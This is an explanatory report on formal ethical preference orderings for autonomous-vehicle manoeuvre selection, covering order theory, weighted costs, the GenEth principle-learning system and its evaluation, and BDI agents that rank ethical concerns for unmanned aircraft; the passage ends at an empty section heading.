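# Formal ethical preference orderings for choosing autonomous vehicle manoeuvres

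## Choosing a manoeuvre as a ranking problem

An autonomous vehicle's planning software repeatedly generates possible manoeuvres, such as braking in lane or swerving. For each manoeuvre, it computes a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path and its speed over time, and then it selects one. Usually at least one trajectory is safe, legal and comfortable, so the choice raises no ethical difficulty. Occasionally every trajectory breaks a rule or puts someone at risk. A formal ethical preference ordering is a precise method for determining which of the available manoeuvres are ethically preferable to others, and it can be run by a program and inspected by a person.

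Researchers have built such orderings from ranked lists of concerns, hierarchies of traffic rules, principles learned from ethicists' verdicts, or deontic logic (the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition). All of them use a few ideas from order theory, the mathematics of "at least as good as". Their designers also have to decide how preferable manoeuvres relate to permissible ones, which are those allowed by the norms in force, whether or not they are the best option.

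### One road, three manoeuvres

Suppose the ego vehicle, the one choosing a manoeuvre, is on a two-lane road with an obstacle ahead in its lane. A double line that traffic may not cross separates it from the lane to its left, where a car is approaching. The ego vehicle can brake in lane, but it is too close to stop and will hit the obstacle at low speed. It can swerve across the line, pass the obstacle and return to its lane, which will probably work but will force the oncoming driver to brake hard or drive onto the verge. Or it can keep going and hit the obstacle without slowing down.

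Engineers have studied similar situations for years. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that meets a blocked lane and can stop, pass on the left or pass on the right. The thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* reports experiments with a vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, cites a real incident in Romania in which someone fell into the path of a Tesla, which steered across the road to avoid them and hit an oncoming vehicle.

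Suppose three rules matter here, and an engineer gives each manoeuvre a violation score for how badly its trajectory breaks each rule, with zero meaning full compliance. The figures are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to own occupants | Risk to oncoming driver | Crossing the double line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hold speed | 6 | 0 | 0 |

### Kinds of ordering

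A pairwise preference is a judgement that one option is at least as good as another, and it is strict when the reverse does not hold. Under the most cautious test, one manoeuvre is at least as good as another only if it scores no higher under any rule. By this test, braking is strictly preferable to holding speed because it scores 2 rather than 6 for the occupants and the same under every other rule. Braking and swerving are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other, because swerving is better for the occupants but worse for the oncoming driver. Swerving and holding speed are incomparable for the same reason.

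This relation is a preorder. Every option is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A preorder may leave pairs unranked and may contain ties between different options. On the double line alone, for instance, braking and holding speed tie at zero, and swerving ranks below both. In the standard terminology, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a partial order is a preorder with no ties between distinct options, and a total order is a partial order that leaves no pair unranked. The comparison across all three rules gives a partial order on the three manoeuvres. The comparison on the line alone ranks every pair but contains a tie, so it is a total preorder but not a total order.

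Incomparable options are not tied. If they were, the scores would make braking equal to swerving and swerving equal to holding speed, so braking would have to equal holding speed, but it is strictly better. A tie between braking and swerving would also mean that slightly better brakes made braking preferable, but cutting the braking score from 2 to 1.9 leaves the two incomparable.

One way to remove incomparability is to rank the rules themselves. A lexicographic order compares options on the most important rule first and goes to the next rule only to break a tie. With the occupants' safety on top, the order is swerve, brake, hold speed. With the oncoming driver's safety on top, braking and holding speed tie at zero, and the occupants' risk breaks the tie in favour of braking, so the order is brake, hold speed, swerve. Both are total orders on these manoeuvres. Awkwardly, the second ranks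 driving into the obstacle at full speed above swerving, and it would still do so if the occupants' score were 60 instead of 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes a lexicographic preference as giving the first good absolute priority, which means that no amount of a lesser good can make up for any loss of it.

### Cycles, and choosing without a best option

Now imagine a reviewer who compares the manoeuvres two at a time and lets whatever stands out decide each pair. Braking beats holding speed because the impact is gentler. Holding speed beats swerving because it leaves the oncoming driver alone. Swerving beats braking because it avoids hitting the obstacle at all. Each verdict has something to be said for it, and together they form a cycle in which every manoeuvre loses to another. (Majority voting can produce the same pattern from voters who are each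 perfectly consistent.)

Software that compared two manoeuvres and then compared the winner with the third would return an answer, but the answer would depend on which pair it compared first. If it starts with braking and holding speed, it ends with swerving. If it starts with holding speed and swerving, it ends with braking. If it starts with swerving and braking, it ends with holding speed, which drives the car into the obstacle at full speed. Transitivity rules this out because a chain of strict preferences cannot lead back to the manoeuvre it started from.

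A selection procedure does not need full transitivity, however. If the set of options is finite and strict preference contains no cycles, a weaker property called acyclicity, at least one option will have nothing strictly better than it. There are also rules for choosing when preferences do form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from Schwarz that discards an option only if another beats it outside a cycle, but on the reviewer's verdicts this rule would keep all three manoeuvres.

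Transitivity can also fail when a designer ignores differences too small to matter, such as a centimetre in the gap to the oncoming car. Each gap then counts as equal to one a centimetre narrower, so if equality were transitive, a comfortable pass would count as equal to a collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic version, a thousand cups of coffee that each contain one more grain of sugar than the last.

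Acyclicity guarantees an option that no other beats, but not a best option. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other and maximal if no other is better. In the partial order on the three manoeuvres, braking and swerving are both maximal and neither is optimal. Wongpiromsarn calls a trajectory "optimal" when it is maximal in Sen's sense. Sen argues that a reasoned choice needs only a maximal option, and that an unranked pair does not necessarily mean the reasoning is unfinished. Some gaps in a ranking are tentative and would close with more information, as one might if the ego vehicle knew the oncoming car's speed. Others remain after all the reasoning is done, and the trade-off between risk to one's own passengers and risk to a stranger may be one of these.

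A moving vehicle cannot wait to find out which kind of gap it faces. Sen (1997) noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that a choice may have to be made before the judging is complete. His example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better, although either would be better than starving. On the road, failing to choose means holding speed, which is the only one of the three manoeuvres that is strictly worse than another.

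### How permissible and preferable fit together

An ordering ranks manoeuvres but does not determine which are permissible. Checking each rule separately does not settle this either, because the norms contain exceptions. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes argues that a vehicle that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle, when there is no oncoming traffic, may violate the traffic code without breaking the law. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on experts' views of routine driving, likewise keeps legal compliance as the default but allows constrained deviations when a rule conflicts with a higher-priority value. Designers have connected permission to preference in three main ways, which differ most clearly when every option breaks a norm.

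**Filtering before ranking** discards every manoeuvre that fails the norms, then ranks the rest by other criteria, such as comfort or journey time. A filter that forbids crossing the line and caps the occupants' risk at 2 leaves only braking. Because the method separates permission from preference, no gain in comfort can make a forbidden manoeuvre acceptable. However, a strict filter can leave the vehicle stranded. When Gerdes and Thornton treated both lane boundaries as absolute in their simulation, the car stopped behind the obstacle and could not continue, and the two together formed a larger obstacle for everyone behind.

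If the filter forbids both collisions and crossing the line, it rejects all three manoeuvres in the scene and gives no guidance on which to choose. Designers therefore add a second stage. Gerdes and Thornton describe constraints that hold normally but become very high penalties when no option can satisfy them all, with higher penalties for the more important constraints. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, sort trajectories into levels of validity, partly by a maximum acceptable risk, and choose from the highest level that contains any. If no trajectory is fully valid, their algorithm ignores comfort and progress and minimises only a measure of risk. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a planner that minimises violations after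 another planner has failed to satisfy every rule. They recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve the deliberate violation, with a collision-avoiding fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve. In all three designs the fallback handles the ethically hard cases, so its ordering deserves at least as much scrutiny as the filter.

One approach derives permission from the ordering. A manoeuvre is **permissible when nothing better is available**, that is, when it is maximal in Sen's sense. Braking and swerving are both permissible under the partial order, and holding speed is not. This approach needs no fallback, because a finite set of options always has a maximal member if the ordering has no cycles, however bad the options are. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) uses rulebooks, which order traffic rules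 by priority, and has no concept of infeasibility, on the ground that a vehicle facing only catastrophic outcomes must still choose the least catastrophic.

The drawback is that this changes what "permissible" means. The least bad collision counts as permissible, and nothing records that the vehicle broke a norm. On an empty road, the definition is too strict. If two manoeuvres comply with every law and one is slightly smoother, the other becomes impermissible, a standard few people would apply to a human driver.

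A designer can instead set a threshold for each rule and count only the excess. In Wongpiromsarn's version, the score becomes max(risk − threshold, 0), so a risk at or below the threshold scores zero. If the threshold is 2 for the occupants' risk and zero for the other rules, braking scores zero on every rule. Swerving still has scores of 3 and 1, and holding speed has an excess of 4. Wongpiromsarn calls an option safe when all its excesses are zero, and proves that if any safe option exists, the safe options are exactly those that no other option beats. Braking is the only safe option here, so it is chosen whichever rule ranks highest.

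If the tolerance is lowered to 1, no manoeuvre is safe. The vehicle then compares how far each manoeuvre exceeds the tolerance, taking the rules in order of priority. It swerves if the occupants come first and brakes if the oncoming driver does. The tolerance therefore filters out unsafe manoeuvres when at least one is safe, and when none is, the same ordering still identifies a least bad option. However, changing the tolerance by a single point can determine whether the priorities affect the choice at all.

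Tolerances also address a weakness of lexicographic orders. Halder and colleagues compare violation scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). Strict lexicographic comparison prefers the first pair because its first score is 0.001 lower, even though its second score is 98 higher. They therefore sort scores into bands before comparing them, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can count as the same violation, while 10 km/h counts as a worse one. Fixed bands keep comparisons transitive because every score belongs to exactly one band. Ignoring any sufficiently small difference would make them intransitive again, as in the coffee cup example. Two almost identical scores can still fall into different bands.

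### The usual alternative: one weighted cost

Most planners do not use an explicit ordering of this kind. According to Halder and colleagues, the most common way to set priorities in motion planning is weighting, in which the planner multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. This is practical because a single number ranks every pair of manoeuvres, cannot produce a cycle, and suits standard optimisation software. Weighting also lets a large benefit outweigh a trivial infraction, which a lexicographic order never allows if avoiding that infraction is its top priority.

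The difficulty is choosing the weights. If the occupants' risk has a weight of *a* and the other two rules have a weight of 1 each, braking has a total penalty of 2*a* and swerving has *a* + 4, so braking wins when *a* is below 4 and swerving wins when it is above 4. At 3.9 the totals are 7.8 and 7.9; at 4.1 they are 8.2 and 8.1. A small change to a number with no obvious meaning outside the formula therefore sends the car across the double line. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also found that minor shifts in the weights could change the winner when it scored four trajectories against the reasons of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. With equal weights, an overtake through a small gap came first and cautious following came last, but cautious following won once the policymaker's weight was high enough. Halder and colleagues add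 that suitable weights vary between driving scenarios and that people easily misread them.

Some compromises never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. If three options score (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6), and lower scores are better, any positive weights rank at least one of the first two above the third. A lexicographic order would also pass over the third option, but a partial order would keep it among the options that nothing beats.

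A weighted sum can sometimes reproduce a lexicographic order exactly if the weights differ enough. If every score is a whole number from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 do this for three rules, because the scores act like the digits of a three-digit number. With continuous scores, no function that assigns each option a single number can reproduce the order in general, a result that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Each value of the top score would need its own interval of the number line, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals. Gerdes and Thornton also warn that costs of vastly different sizes can make the optimisation badly behaved in practice, with rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions. They would rather state that the vehicle should avoid a collision however abrupt the steering than weight a collision a million times as heavily as a change of steering angle.

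With an explicit ordering, no sum of lesser considerations can outweigh a higher priority, and a person can trace the reasons for a choice. If the oncoming driver's safety ranks highest and the vehicle brakes, the explanation is that swerving would have put that driver at more risk. The weighted sum shows only that one manoeuvre's total, 7.8, is less than the other's, 7.9.

The two methods can also work together. A preorder can rank some rules strictly above others and leave others equal, and a designer can combine the equally ranked rules in a weighted sum. Gerdes and Thornton favour a similar mixture, with collision avoidance as a firm rule and traffic law as a cost, because human drivers already treat much of traffic law that way. In cities, for example, drivers cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car instead of waiting for its driver to come back.

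## GenEth: learning which action is preferable from agreed cases

Different rankings of the same traffic rules can produce different manoeuvres from the same car, and order theory cannot determine which ranking is right. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, proposed taking the ranking from ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that collects pairs of actions where ethicists agree on which is preferable, then infers a general rule, called a principle, for comparing other pairs. They published a journal version in 2018.

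The approach rests on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another duty overrides it. According to *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), Ross's defenders have offered no rule for deciding which duty takes priority, but have held that the answer is intuitively obvious in particular cases. GenEth is an attempt to infer the missing rule from those cases. Unlike a lexicographic order, it gives no duty permanent priority. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson rejects fixed hierarchies because any duty may have to give way to others in some situation.

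### Duties, cases and principles

GenEth represents each action as a tuple, an ordered list of whole numbers that show how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. A positive number means satisfaction, a negative number means violation, and zero means neither. Higher numbers are therefore better, unlike in a violation score.

The Andersons' driving example concerns whether a car's automated control should take over from a human driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The five relevant duties are preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

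A case is the preferable action's tuple minus the other action's tuple. Suppose the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The agreed answer is to take control, so the case is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), a gain of two on lane-keeping and a loss of two on autonomy. Reversing the subtraction gives a negative case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), which the principle must reject.

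| Case | Situation | Preferable action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
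| 4 | Driver starts to brake for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A principle p(a₁, a₂) returns true if action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. It consists of clauses joined by "or", and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for every duty:

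p(a₁, a₂) is true if Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ for at least one clause (v₁, …, vₙ).

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes this geometrically. The differences form a space with one dimension per feature, and the inequalities divide it into regions that determine which of the two actions to prefer.

### How the program learns

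GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. The rule must be complete, meaning it accepts every positive case, and consistent, meaning it accepts no negative case. GenEth starts with a clause that accepts everything, then raises the clause's lower bounds until it excludes every negative case. Whenever this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to cover that case.

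Case 1 involves only collisions, lane-keeping and autonomy. Each score lies between −1 and 1, so each difference lies between −2 and 2, and the starting clause sets the lower bounds to (−2, −2, −2). The negative case, (0, 0, −2), satisfies this clause. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive case, (0, 0, 2). The principle is now "autonomy difference at least −1".

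In case 2, the negative, (0, −2, 2), passes the autonomy test, so the program raises the lane bound in that clause to −1 to exclude it. The positive, (0, 2, −2), still fails the autonomy test, so the program adds a second clause, "lane difference at least 1".

Case 3 introduces the speed limit and harm to people, but the existing principle already accepts the case and rejects its negative, so the principle doesn't change. Case 4 needs wider scales for collision and harm, which now run from −2 to 2, with differences from −4 to 4. Its negative, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the clause from Case 1, so the program raises that clause's harm bound to −3. The positive case has too low an autonomy difference for that clause and a lane difference of 0, so the program adds a third clause, "collision difference at least 1".

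GenEth also uses wider scales and new duties to handle contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or score an existing feature more finely. It starts with no list of duties and builds one from the ethicist's answers.

After all six cases, the principle accepts a₁ over a₂ if any of these clauses holds:

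1. Lane difference at least 1.
2. Collision difference at least 1.
3. Harm difference at least 1.
4. Speed-limit difference at least 1, and harm difference at least −1.
5. Lane, autonomy, speed-limit and harm differences all at least −1.

The harm figure measures harm prevention, so a difference of 1 means that a₁ protects people better. Under clause 4, which encodes the lesson of the hospital trip, stopping the speeding is preferable unless it would expose someone to much more harm.

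Anderson and Anderson match Case 1 to clause 4 and Case 5 to clause 5, but according to their own list, these matches should be swapped. Case 1 has no speed-limit difference, so it cannot satisfy clause 4, and Case 5 loses two points of autonomy, so it fails clause 5. The error doesn't affect the principle, but it does affect the explanations, because GenEth justifies a decision by tracing it to a clause and then to the cases behind that clause.

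Calculations made for this report show that the six cases are also consistent with more than one principle. Clause 2 is unnecessary because Case 4 also satisfies clause 3. The speed-limit bound in clause 5 could be −3 instead of −1, and the principle would still accept every positive case and reject every negative one. The choice of bound changes what the car does if, for example, mild speeding scores one point and flagrant speeding scores two. Leaving the driver in charge then differs from taking control by (0, 0, 2, −2, 0). With a bound of −1, the principle rejects leaving the driver in charge, so the car takes over. With −3, it accepts both actions, so the car may do either.

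### Whether the principle orders the actions

According to Anderson and Anderson, a principle can define a transitive relation that sorts actions into groups ranked by preference, with actions in the same group tied. Such a relation would be a total preorder. The system then picks any action from the top group. But the learning procedure checks only completeness and consistency on the training cases, and neither guarantees transitivity. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own and use the five published clauses.

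Comparing an action with itself gives five zeros, which satisfy clause 5, so the principle accepts any action over itself. Therefore p must mean "at least as good as", not "better than".

The relation p is not transitive. For example, three actions, A, B and C, might differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. A minus B is −1, which clause 5 allows, so p(A, B) is true. B minus C is also −1, so p(B, C) is true. But A minus C is −2, which no clause allows, so p(A, C) is false. As in the coffee-cup problem, two losses that are each small enough to ignore add up to one that is not. A sorting program that checked only neighbours would accept the list A, B, C as already in order, even though the worst action comes first.

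More cases could fix this particular failure. If ethicists agreed on a pair that differed by a single point of autonomy, the learner would have to raise the autonomy bound to zero. But transitivity requires the principle to accept the sum of any two differences it accepts, and GenEth does not test for that.

The second failure matters more for driving. Suppose a car will hit a person if it stays in its lane and miss them if it leaves. Staying scores (0, 1, 0, 0, −2) and leaving scores (0, −1, 0, 0, 2). Staying is two points better on the lane, so it is preferable to leaving under clause 1. Leaving is four points better on harm, so it is preferable to staying under clause 3. The principle therefore ranks the two actions as equal, and a system allowed to choose any top-ranked action could hit the person.

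Clause 1 has no bound on harm because no training case required one. Only Case 2 involves a difference in lane-keeping, and nobody is in danger in it. The speed-limit clause has a harm bound because the speed limit conflicts with a passenger's medical need in Case 3. If ethicists added the missing case, its negative, (0, 2, 0, 0, −4), would force the learner to add a harm bound to clause 1. A bound of −3 would be enough, but staying in lane would then still tie with leaving it when the difference in harm was three points. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases does not cover everything an assisted-driving system would face, and they expect more cases to refine it.

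The same thing happens with the blocked lane, where the ego vehicle can brake, swerve across the double line or hold speed. The Andersons' principle concerns handing over control, so applying it to manoeuvres takes it beyond its purpose, but their general method is meant to sort any list of actions. Suppose braking scores (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), swerving (1, −1, 0, 0, −1) and holding speed (−2, 1, 0, 0, −2). Braking is strictly better than holding speed. Braking is at least as good as swerving under the lane clause, and swerving is at least as good as braking under the collision clause. Swerving and holding speed are also each at least as good as the other. The car may therefore brake or swerve. These are also the two maximal options in the cautious partial order, but that order left the pairs unranked, whereas GenEth's principle ranks them as equal. Taking the relation's transitive closure would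 be worse, because braking would then tie with holding speed.

The principle still ranks every pair of actions in at least one direction. If clauses 1 to 3 accept neither direction, the actions must match on lane, collision and harm. Clause 4 then favours whichever keeps better to the speed limit, and if they match on that too, clause 5 accepts the one with the higher autonomy score. Strict preference also contains no cycles. A strictly better action cannot be worse on lane, collision or harm, because one of the first three clauses would then accept the reverse. These scores would therefore have to stay constant around any cycle. The speed-limit score would then have to stay constant too, and every step would have to raise autonomy by at least two points, so the cycle could never return to its start. A program can therefore always find an action that no other action strictly beats.

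A tie does not show whether two actions are equally good or whether they involve a conflict that nobody has settled. *Formal Raising* (2026), which also compares actions by the ethical properties they violate, recommends that a system report when its model does not settle the choice, because an arbitrary tie-breaker falsely suggests certainty. GenEth could do this by reporting that different clauses supported each direction. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson suggests picking either action when time runs out and the competing duties are closely tied. That is sensible for close calls, but the choice between hitting a person and leaving the lane is not a close call.

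A weighted sum is always transitive, so it avoids both failures of p. Anderson and Anderson chose logical clauses partly because they had proved in earlier work that linear weights could not capture the relations between duties. Linear weights are enough for the six driving cases, however. Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, give every preferable action the higher total, and they also favour leaving the lane to miss the person. Raising the lane weight from 2 to 10 leaves all six verdicts unchanged, but the car now hits the person. The six cases therefore do not determine whether the car should leave the lane, whether the ordering uses clauses or weights. Someone reading the clauses can at least see this gap, which is hard to spot in a list of weights.

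GenEth has no separate test of permissibility, so only actions in the top group are acceptable. The Andersons intend this. They argue in their 2015 paper that ethics should select the best action in each situation rather than just veto bad ones, because a robot that only avoids forbidden actions may never help anyone.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if its answers match a person's. Their Ethical Turing Test puts the same dilemmas to the program and to ethicists and counts how often they choose the same action. It had 28 multiple-choice questions across four domains: medication reminders, whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper's wording suggests 28 questions per domain, but its total of 140 answers from five ethicists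 implies 28 altogether.)

The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Individual ethicists agreed with it on 75% to 100% of the questions.

The project's own ethicist was the one who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, agreement is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which a complete and consistent principle reproduces the agreed verdict by construction. The other ethicists' answers to these questions show whether the verdicts behind the principle have support outside the project, but not whether the principle generalises.

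The evidence for driving is even more limited, because six of the eight questions were the training cases. The two new ones concerned a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and a driver braking for a hay bale, this time with no vehicle close behind. Each offered two actions, so a random guess would have a 50% chance of matching any one ethicist's answer. Neither involved a conflict between staying in lane and protecting someone's life.

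The test also could not have exposed the failure of transitivity, because every question compared two actions and intransitivity appears only with three or more. The results support the modest claim that a few ethicists mostly accept these verdicts on these dilemmas. The Andersons expected agreement to improve if they reworded the questions to emphasise the ethical features more. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also direct the ethicists towards the features the program already uses, making the test less independent.

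### Ethicists' intuitions as evidence

The method depends on the verdicts being right. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), accepted the Andersons' view that machine ethics should use principles but objected to deriving them from intuitions. An intuition is not an argument, they say, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They also hold that professional ethicists do no better than other people. They admit in a footnote that their evidence for this is indirect. It concerns whether ethicists live up to their stated beliefs, not how reliably they judge cases.

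They add that autonomous vehicles are built mainly to remove human error, so it makes little sense to build human intuitions back in. But a driver who crashes because of tiredness or distraction has made an error of attention, which does not show that the same person's considered view about when to cross a double line is unreliable.

Hooker and Kim's objection about disagreement is stronger. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid the decision, since not choosing is itself a choice. The car approaching the blocked lane is an example. Restricting GenEth to uncontroversial cases may therefore keep disputed judgements out of its training data, but the car could still face situations where ethicists disagree.

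Hooker and Kim also criticise the scoring of autonomy. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager imprisoned, through false testimony, to raise its share price. If ten thousand people benefit by one point each, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the gain, whereas −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. This is an objection to adding up scores, which GenEth's clauses do not do. A clause can require that the loss of autonomy never exceed one point, however large the benefit. GenEth still faces the objection that only an ethicist's judgement determines whether autonomy is at stake or how badly an action violates it. In one of the Andersons' medical cases, a system tells a supervisor that a patient has refused medication. The Andersons count this as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because the patient may dislike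 the report but it does not prevent anything the patient planned to do. They propose instead to test the reasons behind a plan of action for consistency before any ranking.

The Andersons defend relying on ethicists by arguing that ethicists agree about many particular cases even when they disagree about theory, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. When ethicists disagree about a case, GenEth can help show whether they see different features, score the same features differently or weigh them differently. Michael Anderson adds in the 2021 interview that ethics is a field of expertise like any other academic discipline, and that most people's intuitive judgements are partial and inconsistent.

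In the same interview, Susan Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars. The Andersons had long held that machines should not act autonomously when life-and-death decisions arise, partly because even ethicists disagree about them. She now thinks the public should have a say in what such cars do when someone may die, and that the majority view should be adopted, probably society by society. She argues that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but that people may refuse to accept them unless they have had a say. GenEth was designed to learn from agreed cases, so this reverses its method where a driving ordering is most contested. Majority verdicts can also form cycles, in which case no transitive principle can fit them all.

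### Later uses

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose a procedure based on this change of mind. It involves writing short scenarios that represent a choice between values, asking the public about them, and using machine learning to extract principles that could guide both policy and autonomous systems. The verdicts now come from the public, but the aim is still an explicit rule that people can read. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), by contrast, uses reinforcement learning to train a vehicle's ethical decision-making directly on human preference signals.

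*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies GenEth to a simulated and a real robot that care for older people. Dennis and Fisher describe an earlier simulation in which a Nao, a small humanoid robot, repeatedly chose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and alerting an overseer. The Nao's task is closer to choosing a vehicle's manoeuvre than deciding whether to take control is, because the robot has to rank several actions and re-rank them as their scores change.

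A vehicle would also have to produce those scores in a fraction of a second from uncertain sensor data. Dennis and Fisher point out that GenEth, like most systems of its kind, assumes that the ethical information is already in a usable form. The Andersons leave time and probability to whatever component supplies the scores, rather than including them in the principle. A car that detects a pedestrian with 60% probability therefore has to convert that uncertainty into a whole-number score before the principle can compare actions.

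## Agents that rank ethical concerns by seriousness

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, built a system for an unmanned aircraft. Engineers list ethical concerns by hand in order of seriousness, whereas GenEth learns its ranking from ethicists' verdicts. The engineers then use software to prove that the vehicle's decision program follows the list. Lalis Millan Blanquel, an engineer at the University of Sheffield, later adapted the idea to cars that cannot avoid a collision.

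### Belief-desire-intention agents

Both systems are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. They make a vehicle's high-level decisions and leave the steering and braking to conventional control software. An agent's beliefs are the information it has, which may be incomplete or wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is actively pursuing. The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people settle on a goal and then work out how to reach it.

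A programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. In a car, the trigger might be a new belief that an obstacle is ahead, the guard a belief that the next lane is clear, and the body an instruction to change lane. When a trigger occurs, the agent collects the plans whose guards hold and selects one to carry out. It can use an ethical ordering to make that selection.

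### Comparing plans by their gravest violation

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed giving the agent an ethical policy. The general version of this policy ranks four concerns, with harming people the most serious, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Which actions violate the policy depends on the context. Moving ten metres to the left, for example, may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each phase of flight therefore has its own list of concrete concerns, each with a whole-number rank that is higher for more serious concerns.

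One plan is more ethical than another if either of these conditions holds:

1. The other plan violates a concern graver than any that this plan violates.
2. At some rank this plan violates fewer concerns than the other, and at every higher rank their violations match one for one.

If neither condition holds in either direction, the plans tie. The first condition contains an error as printed, because it requires a concern in the second plan's set to outrank every concern in that set, including itself, which is impossible. The comparison only makes sense between the two plans' sets, which is how Dennis (2023) explains it in prose in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*.

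The two conditions amount to a lexicographic order on counts. The agent prefers the plan that violates fewer rank-4 concerns, and breaks ties by comparing the number of violations at rank 3, then rank 2, then rank 1. This order is a total preorder, unlike GenEth's driving principle.

In the group's main example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The planning software offers three routes.

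| Route | Concerns at risk, with ranks | (n₄, n₃, n₂, n₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The agent turns left, even though going straight on would violate the fewest concerns, because the number of violations matters only among those of equal rank. In another example, an aircraft low on fuel can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both options endanger critical infrastructure (rank 4), but the field also endangers objects on the ground (rank 3), so the agent chooses the road.

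The published code for the runway example lists the ranks in reverse, with damage to the aircraft at 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 1. With these ranks, the plan order would instead send the aircraft straight on. The reversal looks like an error, because the group's reported result and its other code listing both follow the ranks in the table.

The method also assumes that the agent is in one known context at a time. Dennis and colleagues point out that if contexts overlapped, a concern from one list might not be comparable with a concern from another, and the agent would need a further rule for choosing. Contexts normally overlap on the road, where a car can be at a junction, near a school and on ice at once.

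### Ranking as a last resort

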